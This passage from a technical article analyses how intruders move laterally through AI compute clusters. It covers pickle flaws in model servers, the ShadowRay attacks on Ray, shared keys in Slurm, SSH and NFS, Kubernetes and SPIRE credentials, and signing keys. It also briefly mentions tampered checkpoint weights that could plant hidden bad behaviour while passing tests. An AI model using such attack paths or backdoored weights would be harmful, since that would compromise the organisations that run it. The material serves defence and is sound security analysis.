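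The researchers then found nearly identical code in other servers. Developers had adapted whole files from one project to another, sometimes with few changes. The vulnerable file in SGLang, another open-source model server, begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Modular, a company that makes AI software, had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for its Max Server.

The only copying Oligo documents is from vLLM to SGLang, and from those two to Modular. Developers of the other projects may have chosen the same convenient function independently. Oligo found the flaw at Meta first, but that does not show that the other projects copied it from there, so the evidence does not establish The Hacker News's claim that Meta's flaw was the root cause.

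The difference between the responses matters once an intruder is inside the cluster. The last column of the table below is inferred from how each fix works and covers only this channel.

| Server | Response by November 2025 | Can a compromised peer still run code this way? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON | No |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format | No |
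| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a keyed check on messages | Yes, if the peer holds the key |
| vLLM | Made the V1 engine the default | Not through V1 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | Probably |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None | Yes |

NVIDIA's fix uses an HMAC, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the code and rejects the message if the two don't match. This keeps out strangers who can reach the port, but a legitimate peer has the key, so an intruder who controls that peer can produce valid codes for malicious messages. Meta and Modular limited messages to plain data, which still helps when the sender is a compromised member of the group. A careful developer would do both, because a peer that can send only plain data may still send harmful orders.

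Oligo also reports finding thousands of ZeroMQ sockets exposed on the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to model servers in use. Its researchers searched for the bytes that ZeroMQ sends to open a connection. This method finds any program that uses ZeroMQ, whether or not it uses pickle or runs a model, so the number of vulnerable servers could be much smaller. Oligo sells a product that detects this kind of attack, but its account of the copied code is stronger evidence because anyone can compare the files.

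The copying weakens one of the defences discussed earlier. An operator who ran vLLM on some nodes and SGLang on others, hoping that a single flaw would not affect both, might have had the same flaw on all of them.

### Vulnerability or documented assumption

PyTorch's developers do not regard any of the behaviour in their security guidance as a vulnerability, and public databases now partly reflect that view. Corgea's *Withdrawn Advisory* contains a report that RPC in versions up to 2.3.1 would deserialize and run malicious functions. The report had a severity score of 9.8 before its publishers withdrew it because it describes known functionality. The security company Tenable still lists a similar entry about RemoteModule, a PyTorch feature for running part of a model on another machine, with a note that several parties dispute it because the behaviour is intended.

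The argument against assigning CVEs to this behavior is that the software is designed to run code on other machines, and its developers already say that it is safe only on a network where every machine is trusted. A CVE normally leads people to install a fixed version. On this view, a fix here would require a redesign that many users would not want, so the entry only produces alarms that nobody can clear. In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user asks what to do about an entry that a commercial scanner still reports. The CVE behind it, CVE-2024-5480, had already been rejected, but the scanner's vendor kept its own entry. One reply says that anyone in a trusted environment can use the software as it is.

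Critics can answer that the software does little to keep TCPStore on a private network, even though its safety depends on this. TCPStore could have listened only on a private interface, at least when the user had specified one, but it listened on all interfaces. PyTorch's developers described this as intentional, while vLLM's developers treated the result as a critical vulnerability in their own software, with a severity score of 9.8.

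The people who need the warning may also never see it. An operator who installs vLLM never calls PyTorch's distributed features directly and may not know they are running. vLLM uses them even on a single machine, where an operator has little reason to read about networks of nodes. Ray's developers have disputed a CVE on grounds similar to PyTorch's, so the operator of one model server may depend on several such warnings at once.

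The severity scores reflect the same disagreement. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* gives that flaw 7.5 rather than 9.8 and calls it moderate. Red Hat argues that the service belongs on an isolated network, that vLLM's documentation makes this clear, and that few deployments use the affected combination of features. Its score therefore assumes a difficult attack from an adjacent network, whereas the official entry assumes an easy attack from anywhere.

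Red Hat's score is reasonable for a company deciding which of thousands of flaws to repair first. It is less helpful for estimating how far a compromise could spread, because the score is lower for an attack that requires adjacent network access, and an intruder who already controls a node probably has that access.

PyTorch's developers seem to treat unsafe loading as a vulnerability only when they have promised that it is safe. They warn against loading untrusted checkpoints in general, but they had described the weights-only mode as safe. When the researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could run code even in that mode, the finding became CVE-2025-32434 (OSV, *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, 2025). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) describes another flaw in the same mode, in which a crafted checkpoint can corrupt memory and might lead to code execution. An attacker gains much the same from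 these flaws as from an unrestricted pickle, but users of the weights-only mode had reason to think they were protected.

This rule is workable for developers, who can use it to decide which reports require a repair. But operators can't rely on it to find every path an attacker could take, because a path can exist without a CVE. An engineer who builds an access graph from a list of known vulnerabilities would leave out PyTorch's connections, because their behaviour is intended, even though they may give the broadest access in the cluster.

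### What has changed in 2026

PyTorch's communication software is changing considerably, mainly to improve speed. TorchComms, a new layer beneath the existing distributed features, gives programs more direct control over groups of communicating processes. Red Hat reports that the new software cuts start-up time with 96,000 GPUs from 265 seconds to 24. Most programs can keep their existing code, although some connections between the old and new parts are still incomplete. Red Hat's article covers speed, flexibility and recovery from faults, but does not mention authentication. Version 2.14, released in September 2026, also adds a new NCCL backend (PyTorch, 2026).

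Faster start-up leaves more time for authentication, since a job now starts in 24 seconds rather than over four minutes. But the 96 seconds of one-by-one checks in the earlier calculation would now make start-up five times as long, and developers who have just removed that delay may be reluctant to bring some of it back. A redesign of the layer that opens the connections would still be a convenient time to add an optional check, which would barely delay small jobs.

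vLLM's developers have repaired particular flaws without changing the general assumption. Their warning about communication between nodes was already in vLLM's *Security Guide* for version 0.8.5, the release that fixed two of the three flaws described above, and it is still in the current documentation. vLLM's developers now advise operators to set a specific address for communication between nodes, to block all incoming connections except those to the public port of the model server, and to open the internal ports only to trusted hosts.

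An operator who follows this advice blocks connections from the rest of the company's network to the model server. The server's own nodes can still connect to each other, because the firewall has to allow traffic between them. In a deployment of eight nodes, an intruder on one can probably still reach the other seven.

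## Shared secrets and trusted clients in Ray, Slurm, SSH and network storage

Operators who don't want to rely on a firewall alone can require every caller to present a secret. The simplest way is to copy the same secret to every machine, and much of the software on AI clusters does this. Other software uses no secret and relies on each client machine to report truthfully which user is making the request. Both designs can keep outsiders out, but the receiver can't tell one insider from another, so an intruder on a single machine can often impersonate many others.

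### Ray before it had authentication

Ray, which vLLM can use to distribute its ranks, is designed to run code on other machines. Users submit jobs to the head node, which coordinates the cluster, and Ray runs them on whichever nodes have free resources. Until late 2025, the open-source version accepted jobs from anyone who could connect to the head node's dashboard.

In late 2023, security researchers reported five vulnerabilities to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. According to Oligo Security's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild*, Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which concerned Ray's lack of authorization for jobs. Like PyTorch's developers, Anyscale defended the behaviour as intended and safe on a controlled network. It agreed that Ray should eventually have authorization, but said that adding it would be complicated and might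 break existing programs. Some operators did not keep Ray on a controlled network, and the results are documented.

By March 2024, Oligo's researchers had found hundreds of compromised clusters in a campaign they named ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign to September 2023 through March 2024. Many of the intruders used the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo estimated that the machines were worth almost a billion dollars, but this figure seems to reflect rental prices rather than anyone's losses. At the highest price Oligo quotes, $858,480 per machine per year, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year.

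The credentials on these clusters were probably the greater danger to their owners. The researchers found database passwords, Hugging Face tokens with permission to overwrite an organisation's models, and private SSH keys that gave access to other machines built from the same image. An intruder who entered through one exposed port could therefore reach systems that had never been exposed.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which Oligo discovered in November 2025. Once inside a cluster, the attackers used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every live node. They needed no further vulnerability or password, so in a cluster of 50 nodes, one open port was enough to run it on all 50. They also added their own SSH keys to accounts in the cluster, and an operator who only closed the port would have left those keys in place.

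Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in one part of their article and over 200,000 in another. They took their figures from Shodan, a search engine that scans internet addresses and records which services answer, so the figures count servers that strangers could reach. The researchers confirmed only some of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, and others were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. The growth is also uncertain, because Lumelsky and Elbaz compare the new figure with "a few thousand" in the first campaign but call the rise tenfold, which would give only tens of thousands. Exposure was clearly widespread, but the number of clusters that attackers took over in the second campaign is unknown.

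### One token for a whole Ray cluster

Anyscale added authentication in Ray 2.52, released on 26 November 2025. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, explains that the team wanted protection that needed little setup and no external identity system. A single token per cluster meets both aims. According to Ray's *Token Authentication*, each client attaches the token to its requests, and the receiving service compares it with the one the cluster started with.

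How nodes get the token depends on how the operator starts the cluster. According to Ray's documentation for version 2.61, Ray's launcher copies the token from the operator's machine to the head node, which passes it to every worker it starts. An operator who starts nodes by hand has to copy the token file to each one. KubeRay, which runs Ray on Kubernetes, generates a token for each cluster and gives it to the containers.

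The token stops callers who can reach the cluster but are not authorized to use it. It would have blocked the ShadowRay attackers' initial access, since they had only a network connection. It also protects developers' own computers. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious web page use a developer's browser to send commands to Ray on the same computer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Ray 2.52 fixed the flaw directly, but the token adds a second barrier because a web page cannot read or guess it.

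Token authentication in Ray does very little to stop an intruder on one node from reaching the others, because every node has a copy of the token and anyone who can read it can submit jobs to the whole cluster. According to Ray's security page, Ray has no separate permissions for the developers who share a cluster and doesn't isolate their jobs from one another. The token therefore shows only that the caller belongs to the cluster.

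A Ray token never expires, so a stolen one keeps working until somebody restarts the cluster with a different one. Ray sends the token in plain text unless the operator encrypts the connection, so an intruder who can listen to the traffic may be able to steal it without breaking into a node.

A compromise can spread beyond one cluster because the launcher reuses the token already on the operator's machine and creates a new one only if none exists. A researcher who launches three clusters of 16 nodes from the same laptop will therefore give all three the same token, unless they choose different ones. An intruder on any node can then submit jobs to all 48 nodes if the network lets them connect. KubeRay avoids this by generating a separate token for each cluster.

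Whether Ray turns authentication on by default depends on the version. In 2.52 it was off, and the day after the release this default was recorded as a vulnerability, GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), with a severity score of 9.8. Saglam still described the feature as optional on 19 August 2026. According to Ray's current documentation, 2.59 turns it on for local clusters and 2.61 for all clusters. Before 2.61, a cluster with several nodes has no authentication unless its operator has enabled it. Operators can still switch it off in 2.61, but a node or client with the wrong setting gets an error rather than an unauthenticated connection.

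Since version 2.55, operators who run Ray on Kubernetes have had the better option of letting Kubernetes check the tokens. Ray's guide explains how to set this up so that each user has their own token and an administrator can permit that user to submit jobs to particular clusters. Removing the permission can take up to about five minutes to take effect, because Ray caches tokens it has recently checked. A token stolen from one researcher then doesn't give access to every cluster, and the administrator can cancel it without affecting other users.

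An intruder on the head node could still collect users' tokens, because the head node receives each one to have it checked. The guide shows that users can log in with an access token for their Google Cloud account, which may be valid for much more than Ray. The nodes of one cluster also share a single identity, so per-user tokens limit a compromised user more than a compromised node.

### How MUNGE vouches for users

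Slurm's cluster key has a more ambitious purpose than Ray's token, because Slurm uses it to establish which user is making a request. Many clusters handle this with MUNGE, a small authentication service that runs on every node. MUNGE's manual describes the process, which goes like this for a researcher who submits a job:

1. The researcher's command asks the MUNGE service on the same machine for a credential.
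2. The service finds out the researcher's user and group numbers from the operating system, so the researcher can't choose them. It adds the time and protects the whole message with the cluster key.
3. The command sends the credential to Slurm's controller.
4. The MUNGE service on the controller's machine uses its copy of the key to check that nobody has altered the credential. It also checks that the credential hasn't expired and that nobody has already used it on that machine.

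Before MUNGE, programs often forwarded a user's identity through rsh, an old tool for running commands on other machines. Rsh required root rights and a port from a small reserved range, which limited how many connections a machine could make, and the receiver could not check the identity. MUNGE lets programs without root rights create and check credentials, and they do not have to contact a central server each time. This helps considerably on a cluster of several thousand nodes, where a large job may start on all of them at once.

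But step 2 is only as reliable as the machine it runs on. Root can run a program under any user number, and the local service will certify that number. Root can also copy the key and make credentials elsewhere, even after the operator has disconnected the compromised node. An intruder with root on one node can therefore pose as any user to every Slurm service that accepts the key. OSG (2026), a US consortium for shared research computing, warns that stolen key material also lets an intruder pose as root.

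Compute nodes also require a second credential, the controller's authorization for a job step, but it adds little protection here. In the MUNGE setup that SchedMD documents, Slurm uses MUNGE for this credential too, so someone with the key can probably forge both.

Step 4 has a smaller gap. Each machine remembers only the credentials it has seen itself, so an intruder who intercepts one may be able to use it once on every other machine before it expires. MUNGE's developers acknowledge this in its manual. A program can prevent this reuse by including the destination's address in the credential.

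For years, a flaw in MUNGE let ordinary users obtain the key. In February, Dunlap (2026) reported in *CVE-2026-25506* that any local attacker could extract key material from the running service and use it to impersonate others. The flaw affected versions 0.5 to 0.5.17. On a cluster where 200 users can run jobs on 64 nodes, an intruder would normally need root on one of the nodes to get the key. With the flaw, access to any one of the 200 accounts on any node would be enough. Dunlap, who maintains MUNGE, knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

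A copied key still works after a site installs the repaired version, so Dunlap also advised sites to generate new keys. OSG warned that replacing the key requires stopping MUNGE on the entire cluster, which interferes with running jobs. RWTH Aachen, a German university, scheduled maintenance to replace its key after a flaw of this kind and asked users to look for jobs they didn't recognise. This request was sensible because Slurm treats a job submitted with a forged credential like any other job from that user.

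Slurm now has its own replacement for MUNGE. Every node still holds the same key, so root on one node is just as dangerous. Since version 24.05, however, operators can keep several keys in use at once, give each an expiry date, and replace a key without restarting the whole cluster. This makes it practical to change keys regularly rather than only after an emergency. If operators change them monthly, for example, a stolen key stops working within a month.

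Slurm can also accept signed per-user tokens from machines that only submit jobs. A login node that uses them doesn't need the cluster key, so an intruder with root there gets the tokens of the people who use that node but can't forge credentials for other users. SchedMD supports these tokens only between clients and servers, so the compute nodes still need the shared key. SchedMD also offers encrypted connections with a separate certificate for the controller, which helps a node check that it is talking to the real controller.

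### SSH keys in shared home directories

SSH, the standard tool for logging in to Linux machines remotely, can authenticate users with key pairs instead of a shared secret. Each user creates a pair, keeps the private key and adds the public key to a list of accepted keys in their home directory. Whoever has the private key can log in to any machine with that list.

On most research clusters, every node uses the same home directories over the network. A single entry in a user's list of authorized SSH keys can then let the user into all of the nodes, which is convenient for inspecting jobs or copying files. Many users also keep a private key in their home directory so that they can log in from one node to another, or to a different computing centre. An intruder who reads that key can pose as the user wherever it is valid. If the intruder can write to the directory, they can also add their own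 key to the list and return even after the user changes their password.

In May 2020, ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, closed to its users after intruders compromised its login nodes. Centres in Germany and Switzerland also closed systems around the same time. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, reported that attackers were using stolen SSH credentials to move between sites and were mining cryptocurrency on some of the machines. Researchers often have accounts at several centres, so their keys connected institutions that had no common administrator or network.

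ARCHER's operators cancelled all existing passwords and SSH keys. They then required both a password and a key protected by a passphrase, so that a copied key file would no longer be enough to log in. A passphrase is less useful once an intruder has root on the machine where the user types it. Users can also limit the damage by using a different key for each centre and keeping private keys off shared storage. Centres can issue SSH certificates that expire after a day, although an intruder who obtains the signing key can issue certificates for any user. On Slurm clusters, administrators can refuse SSH logins to a compute node unless the user has a job there, which reduces the number of nodes an intruder can reach with a stolen key.

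Cloud platforms often manage the SSH keys themselves so that a customer can connect to a new machine without preparation. NVIDIA's Brev, a platform for developing on rented GPU machines, works this way. According to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, an intruder had access to Brev from 4 to 20 October 2026. NVIDIA told affected customers that the intruder might have obtained the SSH keys that Brev had set up for their machines. It replaced the keys and said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused them, but it didn't say how the intruder got in or whether they had reached customers' data.

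A platform that stores its customers' keys gives an intruder one place from which to reach machines belonging to many unrelated organisations. Giving each customer separate keys doesn't change this if all the keys are in the same store. Central management did make the repair much quicker than in 2020, because NVIDIA could replace the keys on its customers' machines itself. But any stolen key would still have worked during the 16 days before the repair. Tom's Hardware also cites two cases from the security company Wiz in which attackers used stolen keys for Amazon's AI service. With one of those keys, attackers made about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. Replacing keys only after discovering a theft may therefore be too late.

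### Storage that believes its clients

Network File System (NFS) is a common way to give every node the same files. In its traditional mode, the server accepts whatever user number the client machine sends. This was reasonable when one department administered both the server and the client. It is still simple to set up, adds almost no work to each request, and lets a job run for weeks without anyone logging in again.

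An intruder with an ordinary account on a node gains little from this, because the node's operating system reports their real user ID. An intruder with root can report any user ID and so read or change the files of every user on that storage. Servers commonly refuse to accept root's ID, but that protects only root's own files, because the intruder can still report any researcher's ID.

Keeping credentials on a traditional NFS server can defeat the separation they provide. Ray stores its token by default in a file in the user's home directory, and its documentation tells users to make that file readable only by themselves. SSH users get similar advice about their private keys. On a traditional NFS server, these permissions don't stop someone with root on another client from reading the files. In the earlier example of 64 nodes and eight jobs, a separate key for each job limited an intruder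 to eight nodes. If the eight keys are in home directories on such a server, an intruder with root on any node can read them all and reach all 64 nodes.

NFS can instead require each user to present a ticket from Kerberos, the login system in the Heat-ray study. An intruder with root on a node can still steal the tickets of people using that node, but can't create tickets for anyone else. If 200 researchers have files on the server and three of them have jobs on the compromised node, the intruder gets access to only those three people's files.

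Long jobs are the main difficulty with Kerberos, because a ticket often lasts less than a day, while a training job may wait in a queue over a weekend and then run for a month. The operator has to arrange for the tickets to be renewed while the researcher is away, and whatever renews them becomes another place where an intruder can find them. Many sites understandably keep the traditional mode on an internal network. They can still reduce the risk, without tickets, by letting each client access only the directories that its jobs need.

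### Poisoned checkpoints and shared caches

PyTorch's traditional checkpoint format uses pickle, so an intruder who can change a checkpoint can take over the account of whoever loads it, without first impersonating that user. With the Hugging Face tokens that Oligo found, an intruder could extend this attack outside the cluster by replacing a published model that other organisations download.

The most thorough fix is a file format that can't contain instructions, and the best known is Hugging Face's safetensors. A safetensors file first describes each block of numbers, including its name, type and size, and then lists the numbers. The loader copies them into memory and doesn't need to call any functions. PyTorch's weights-only mode is meant to give similar protection, but it still interprets a restricted form of pickle and has had the flaws described earlier.

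Other files in the directory can still be unsafe after the weights change format. Some models come with Python files that define their architecture, and a training job may save its other settings with pickle. PyTorch's compiler can also cache the programs it generates so that later jobs start faster. If several users share that cache, each of them runs code that somebody else could have written. Changing the data format can't prevent this, because the cache has to contain code. Giving each user a separate cache removes the risk, but PyTorch then compiles the same programs more than once.

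A file without code can also contain altered weights. Someone who changes them may be able to make a model give bad answers to certain inputs while it performs normally in tests, and the loader won't detect the change. To make changes detectable, the job that saves a checkpoint can compute a hash, a short value that changes if any part of the file does, and record it somewhere that other users can't modify. Nodes then recompute the hash and compare it with the recorded one before they load the file. One process reading two gigabytes per second would take about 33 minutes to check the four-terabyte model mentioned earlier, but 64 nodes that each check a different part would take about half a minute. The check doesn't help if the intruder already controlled the job when it saved the checkpoint, because the recorded hash will match the altered weights.

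## Separate identities for machines and workloads

Instead of sharing one secret, each machine and each program can have its own credential with its own permissions. The receiver of a request can then identify the caller and refuse requests that the caller has no need to make. The operator can also revoke one credential without interrupting the other machines and programs.

The main difficulty is the number of credentials. A cluster of 64 nodes with ten programs on each needs 704 of them, one per node and one per program, and some service has to issue and renew them automatically. That service also has to identify a newly started machine before the machine has any credential.

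### How a Kubernetes node gets its certificate

In Kubernetes, the main part of the control plane is the API server, through which other components read and change the state of the cluster. Each node runs a program called the kubelet, which gets its instructions from the API server and starts the pods assigned to that node. The kubelet normally authenticates with a certificate that contains the node's name. Kubernetes' *TLS bootstrapping* describes how a new node can get one:

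1. The operator puts a bootstrap token on the node. This token should allow little more than requesting a certificate.
2. The kubelet presents the token to the API server and submits a certificate request for itself.
3. A person or an automatic controller approves the request.
4. The control plane signs the certificate with the key of the cluster's certificate authority (CA), and the kubelet downloads it.

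The certificate is valid for a year by default, and the kubelet can renew it automatically.

Operators may use a single bootstrap token for the entire cluster, which makes the token itself a shared secret. If they also approve certificate requests automatically, anyone who finds the token can probably obtain a node certificate without having a real node. Operators can avoid this by issuing one token per node, or by disabling the tokens' access once all the nodes have joined.

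### How a pod gets its token

A pod's identity is a service account, which belongs to a namespace (a named division of the cluster). The pod proves this identity with a signed token. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, a new pod gets its token as follows:

1. If the pod's configuration doesn't name a service account, Kubernetes assigns the one called "default" in that namespace.
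2. Kubernetes adds a small storage volume to the pod to hold the token.
3. The kubelet requests a token from the API server, which signs one that contains the account, the pod, the intended recipient and an expiry time.
4. The kubelet writes the token to a file in the volume, and the program in the pod attaches it to its requests.

The default lifetime is one hour. The kubelet starts to replace the token after 80% of that time, or 48 minutes.

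Older versions of Kubernetes stored a permanent token for each service account and copied it into the pods. Kubernetes' *KEP-1205* (2019), the design document for the current system, explains that a stolen token worked for as long as the account existed, and that any service that received one could use it to pose as the sender elsewhere. Now a service should reject a token that names a different recipient, and the API server rejects a token whose pod no longer exists.

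Kubernetes has no separate command for canceling a pod's token early, so operators do it by deleting the pod. This is a small inconvenience for a web server, because Kubernetes can start another copy, but deleting the pod for one rank of a large training job may mean stopping the whole job and resuming from the last checkpoint.

The one-hour limit is also weaker than it looks, because the API server reports a lifetime of about an hour to the kubelet but accepts the token for a year. The new system's designers added this extension as a transitional measure because many older programs read their token once and would fail when it expired. It applies to the tokens that Kubernetes adds to pods by default, unless an administrator turns it off. With the extension on, a token copied at the start of a month-long training job works until the job's pod disappears.

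Services outside the cluster can accept pod tokens too. Kubernetes' *KEP-4412* gives the example of a program that uses its token to fetch a secret from a cloud provider's vault, so that nobody has to keep a permanent password in the cluster. But an outside service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a deleted pod's token until it expires. To detect the deletion, the service has to send the token to the API server for review.

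A pod's token also works from machines other than the node the pod runs on. Recent versions of Kubernetes include the node's name in the token, and Kubernetes' *KEP-4193* explains that an outside service can compare this name with the machine that is calling, if it has another way to identify that machine. The API server doesn't make this comparison, so an intruder can copy a token from one node and use it from anywhere that can reach the API server. Each token now has a unique ID that appears in the audit log, which helps an investigator find out which token was used for a suspicious request and who obtained it.

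### What a compromised node can read

A kubelet needs access to the passwords and keys that its pods use, which Kubernetes stores in objects called secrets. As of version 1.6, every kubelet could read all the secrets in the cluster and change every node and pod. The proposal to restrict this access, *Kubelet Authorizer*, noted that an intruder on one node could therefore obtain credentials to modify the other nodes.

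The Node authorizer removes most of these edges. It lets a kubelet read only the secrets used by pods on its own node, and request tokens only for those pods. According to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, the authorizer now also stops kubelets from reading other nodes' pods, a restriction that became stable in version 1.34. If each of 64 nodes runs ten pods and each pod has its own secret, the authorizer reduces the number of secrets an intruder with root on one node can read through the kubelet's account from 640 to ten.

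A separate component called NodeRestriction limits a kubelet to modifying its own node and the pods on it. If an operator enables only the Node authorizer, a kubelet may be able to modify other nodes and their pods. Both components also depend on the kubelet's credential having the standard group and name. Some deployments use other credentials, and their kubelets get permissions another way and may have much broader ones.

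The remaining risk depends on which pods share a node. Palo Alto Networks found that many platforms ran a privileged helper on every node. These helpers remain a risk because the Node authorizer has to let each kubelet use its own helper's credentials. Operators can reduce the risk by giving the helpers fewer permissions. They can also keep powerful programs that need only one copy off nodes that run other people's jobs.

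### Cloud roles and the metadata service

Machines in a cloud also have to authenticate to the provider's services, for example to read training data from storage. The operator can attach a role, which is a set of permissions, to a virtual machine. A program on that machine then requests temporary credentials for the role from the metadata service, which the provider runs at an internal address. The credentials usually last a few hours, and the program can request new ones. The machine therefore needs no permanent key that someone could leave in a container image or a shared home directory.

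The metadata service identifies the machine but not the program, so in effect it treats every program on the machine as trusted. If ten pods share a virtual machine and one of them needs permission to overwrite checkpoints, an intruder in any of the other nine may be able to get the same permission.

Amazon's newer version of the service requires callers to obtain a session token first, which makes it harder for an outsider to trick a web application into fetching the credentials. But an intruder who can already run code on the machine can usually obtain that token the same way a legitimate program does.

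On shared machines, it is better to block pods from the metadata service and have each one exchange its Kubernetes token for its own cloud role. The operator can then grant permission to overwrite checkpoints only to the pod that needs it. An intruder confined to a neighbouring pod normally can't read that pod's token, though one with root on the node still can.

### SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identities that works across different clouds and schedulers, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIRE server issues the credentials, and a SPIRE agent on each node delivers them to individual programs. The operator first registers each workload with the server, listing the properties that a process must have, such as its user number or Kubernetes service account, and the nodes where it may run. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* then describes two checks, on the node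 and on the workload:

1. The agent sends the server evidence of which machine it is running on. On Amazon's cloud, this is an identity document from the provider, which the server checks with Amazon. SPIRE's developers call this node attestation.
2. The server gives the agent a certificate of its own and sends it the registrations for that node.
3. The agent requests a certificate for each of these workloads and stores them in a local cache.
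4. A program requests its identity through a local connection. The agent gets the program's process number from the operating system, looks up its properties and compares them with the registrations. This is workload attestation.
5. If they match, the agent gives the program its certificate and private key.

The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and the agent renews it automatically.

SPIRE's developers use the word "attestation" more broadly than hardware engineers do. A node can prove its identity with a key in a security chip, a Kubernetes token, or a single-use join token. These methods identify the machine but don't show whether somebody has changed its software.

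Once two programs have certificates, they can use mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends prove their identity. Each end sends its certificate and signs part of the exchange with the matching private key. The other end verifies the signature and checks the certificate against a trust bundle, which Evertrust describes as the set of CA certificates and public keys that members of a trust domain use to verify each other. The receiver then decides whether to allow the caller's request. The private key never crosses the network, so a service that accepts a connection can't reuse the caller's credential elsewhere, as it could with a token.

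An operator can give each rank in a training job its own certificate for mutual TLS, but PyTorch's TCPStore doesn't require one, and NCCL's traffic over InfiniBand or NVLink doesn't use TLS. Separate identities can therefore protect requests to the registry, the storage service or the control plane while the ranks still accept one another without verifying identity.

An intruder with root access on a node can defeat workload attestation, because the agent relies on that node's operating system to identify programs. The intruder can make a process look like any workload registered there, or take the certificates from the agent's memory. How far the damage spreads then depends on which workloads the server has registered for that node.

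Suppose each node in the earlier cluster of 64 nodes and eight jobs obeys only members of its own job. If the operator registers each job for its own eight nodes, an intruder with root on one node gets one job's identity and access to eight nodes. Registering all eight jobs for the whole group of GPU machines is easier and lets the scheduler place them anywhere, but each agent then receives all eight identities, and an intruder with root on any node can reach all 64. Updating the registrations whenever a job starts or ends would keep access limited to eight nodes, but it would require close coordination between the scheduler and the SPIRE server.

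### How long a stolen credential works

Short lifetimes help against a thief who has only a copy of a credential. If an administrator has turned off the one-year extension for pod tokens, the token in a pod's file is between zero and 48 minutes old, so a stolen copy works for another 12 to 60 minutes, or 36 on average.

An intruder who stays on the node can read each new token as it arrives, about 900 of them over 30 days. A short token lifetime therefore doesn't shorten an undetected intrusion, but it can end access soon after the operator removes the intruder.

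The Kubernetes API server checks a node's certificate but not which machine is using it, and the certificate allows its holder to request tokens for every pod on the node. An intruder who copies the certificate and its key can probably keep requesting new tokens from elsewhere after losing access to the machine. Kubernetes can't revoke a single client certificate, so the operator has to remove the node's pods. If the operator then rebuilds the machine, it should have a new name, because the stolen certificate would still be valid for the old one.

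| Stolen credential | What it gives access to | How long a copy works |
|---|---|---|
| Ray's shared token | The whole Ray cluster | Until someone restarts the cluster with a new token |
| Pod token, extension off | Whatever the service account may use | Up to an hour |
| Pod token, default settings | Whatever the service account may use | Up to a year, or until the pod is gone |
| Node certificate | The node's pods and their secrets | Up to a year by default |
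| Cloud role credentials | Whatever the role may use | Usually a few hours |
| SPIRE workload certificate | Services that accept that workload | About an hour |
| Signing key | Any identity it can issue | Until services stop accepting the key |

### Broad permissions

Separate identities achieve little if they all have broad permissions. If every node's credential lets its holder start programs on any other node, an intruder who steals one can reach the whole cluster, just as with a shared key. The operator can at least see which credential the intruder used, but by then the intruder may have taken others.

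Kubernetes' defaults make it easy to grant more permissions than necessary. All pods that don't name a service account share the default one in their namespace. If one pod needs to read secrets and a developer adds that permission to the default account, every other pod using the account gets it too.

Permission to create pods also lets its holder start a pod under any service account in the same namespace and so obtain that account's token. A program that launches training jobs needs this permission. If an operator puts every team's jobs in one namespace, an intruder who takes over the launcher can use all of the teams' accounts. Giving each team its own namespace and launcher would limit the intruder to one team's accounts.

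Operators have an understandable reason to grant more permissions than necessary. A missing permission may stop a training job days after it started, for example when it first tries to write to a particular directory, whereas an unnecessary permission causes no visible problem until somebody misuses it. To find unnecessary permissions, administrators can use audit logs to compare the permissions an account has with those it has used over several weeks, though they still have to allow for rare tasks, such as restoring a checkpoint after a fault.

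### The signing key

All of these systems depend on signing keys. A Kubernetes cluster signs service-account tokens with one key and node certificates with another, the CA key, while a SPIRE server has keys for signing its workloads' credentials. An intruder who copies a token-signing key can choose the identity, pod and expiry time in each token they forge, so expiry times and binding to a pod do little to limit them. Forged tokens played a part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

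Far fewer machines hold the signing key than would hold a shared secret, so an intruder is less likely to get it. Suppose each machine has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. If all 64 nodes hold a shared key, the chance that an intruder gets it is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. If only three control-plane machines hold a signing key, the chance is about 3%. Attackers may try harder to reach those three, so the real advantage is probably smaller. However, operators can also protect three machines more carefully than 64.

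Kubernetes traditionally keeps its token-signing key in a file that the API server reads at start-up. The Kubernetes proposal *KEP-740* (2019) warns that anyone with privileged access to the API server's files could copy the key. Since version 1.36, operators have had a stable way to leave signing to an external service that never releases the key, such as a cloud provider's key manager or a dedicated security device. The developers measured about one extra millisecond per token request for the added connection, excluding the external service's own processing time. Operators can also replace the key regularly with less effort, because the API server doesn't need a restart. External signing covers only tokens, so the CA key for node certificates needs its own protection.

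An external signing service prevents an intruder from stealing the key but not from misusing it. An intruder who controls the API server may still be able to get false tokens signed, just as an intruder on a node can keep collecting new tokens. Once the operator removes the intruder, the intruder can't forge more tokens, but existing forgeries work until they expire. If the intruder had copied the key, the operator would have to replace it and reissue every token.

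Operators of SPIFFE systems face a similar choice. *Signing key management*, a vendor's guide, explains that SPIRL's default setup stores the encrypted signing key in the cluster, together with the key that decrypts it. An intruder who can read the right Kubernetes secrets could therefore recover the signing key. Moving the decryption key to an external service protects it from someone who can only read the cluster's secrets. The SPIRE server still needs protection, because an intruder who can change its registrations can obtain false identities without seeing the signing key.

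### What intruders look for

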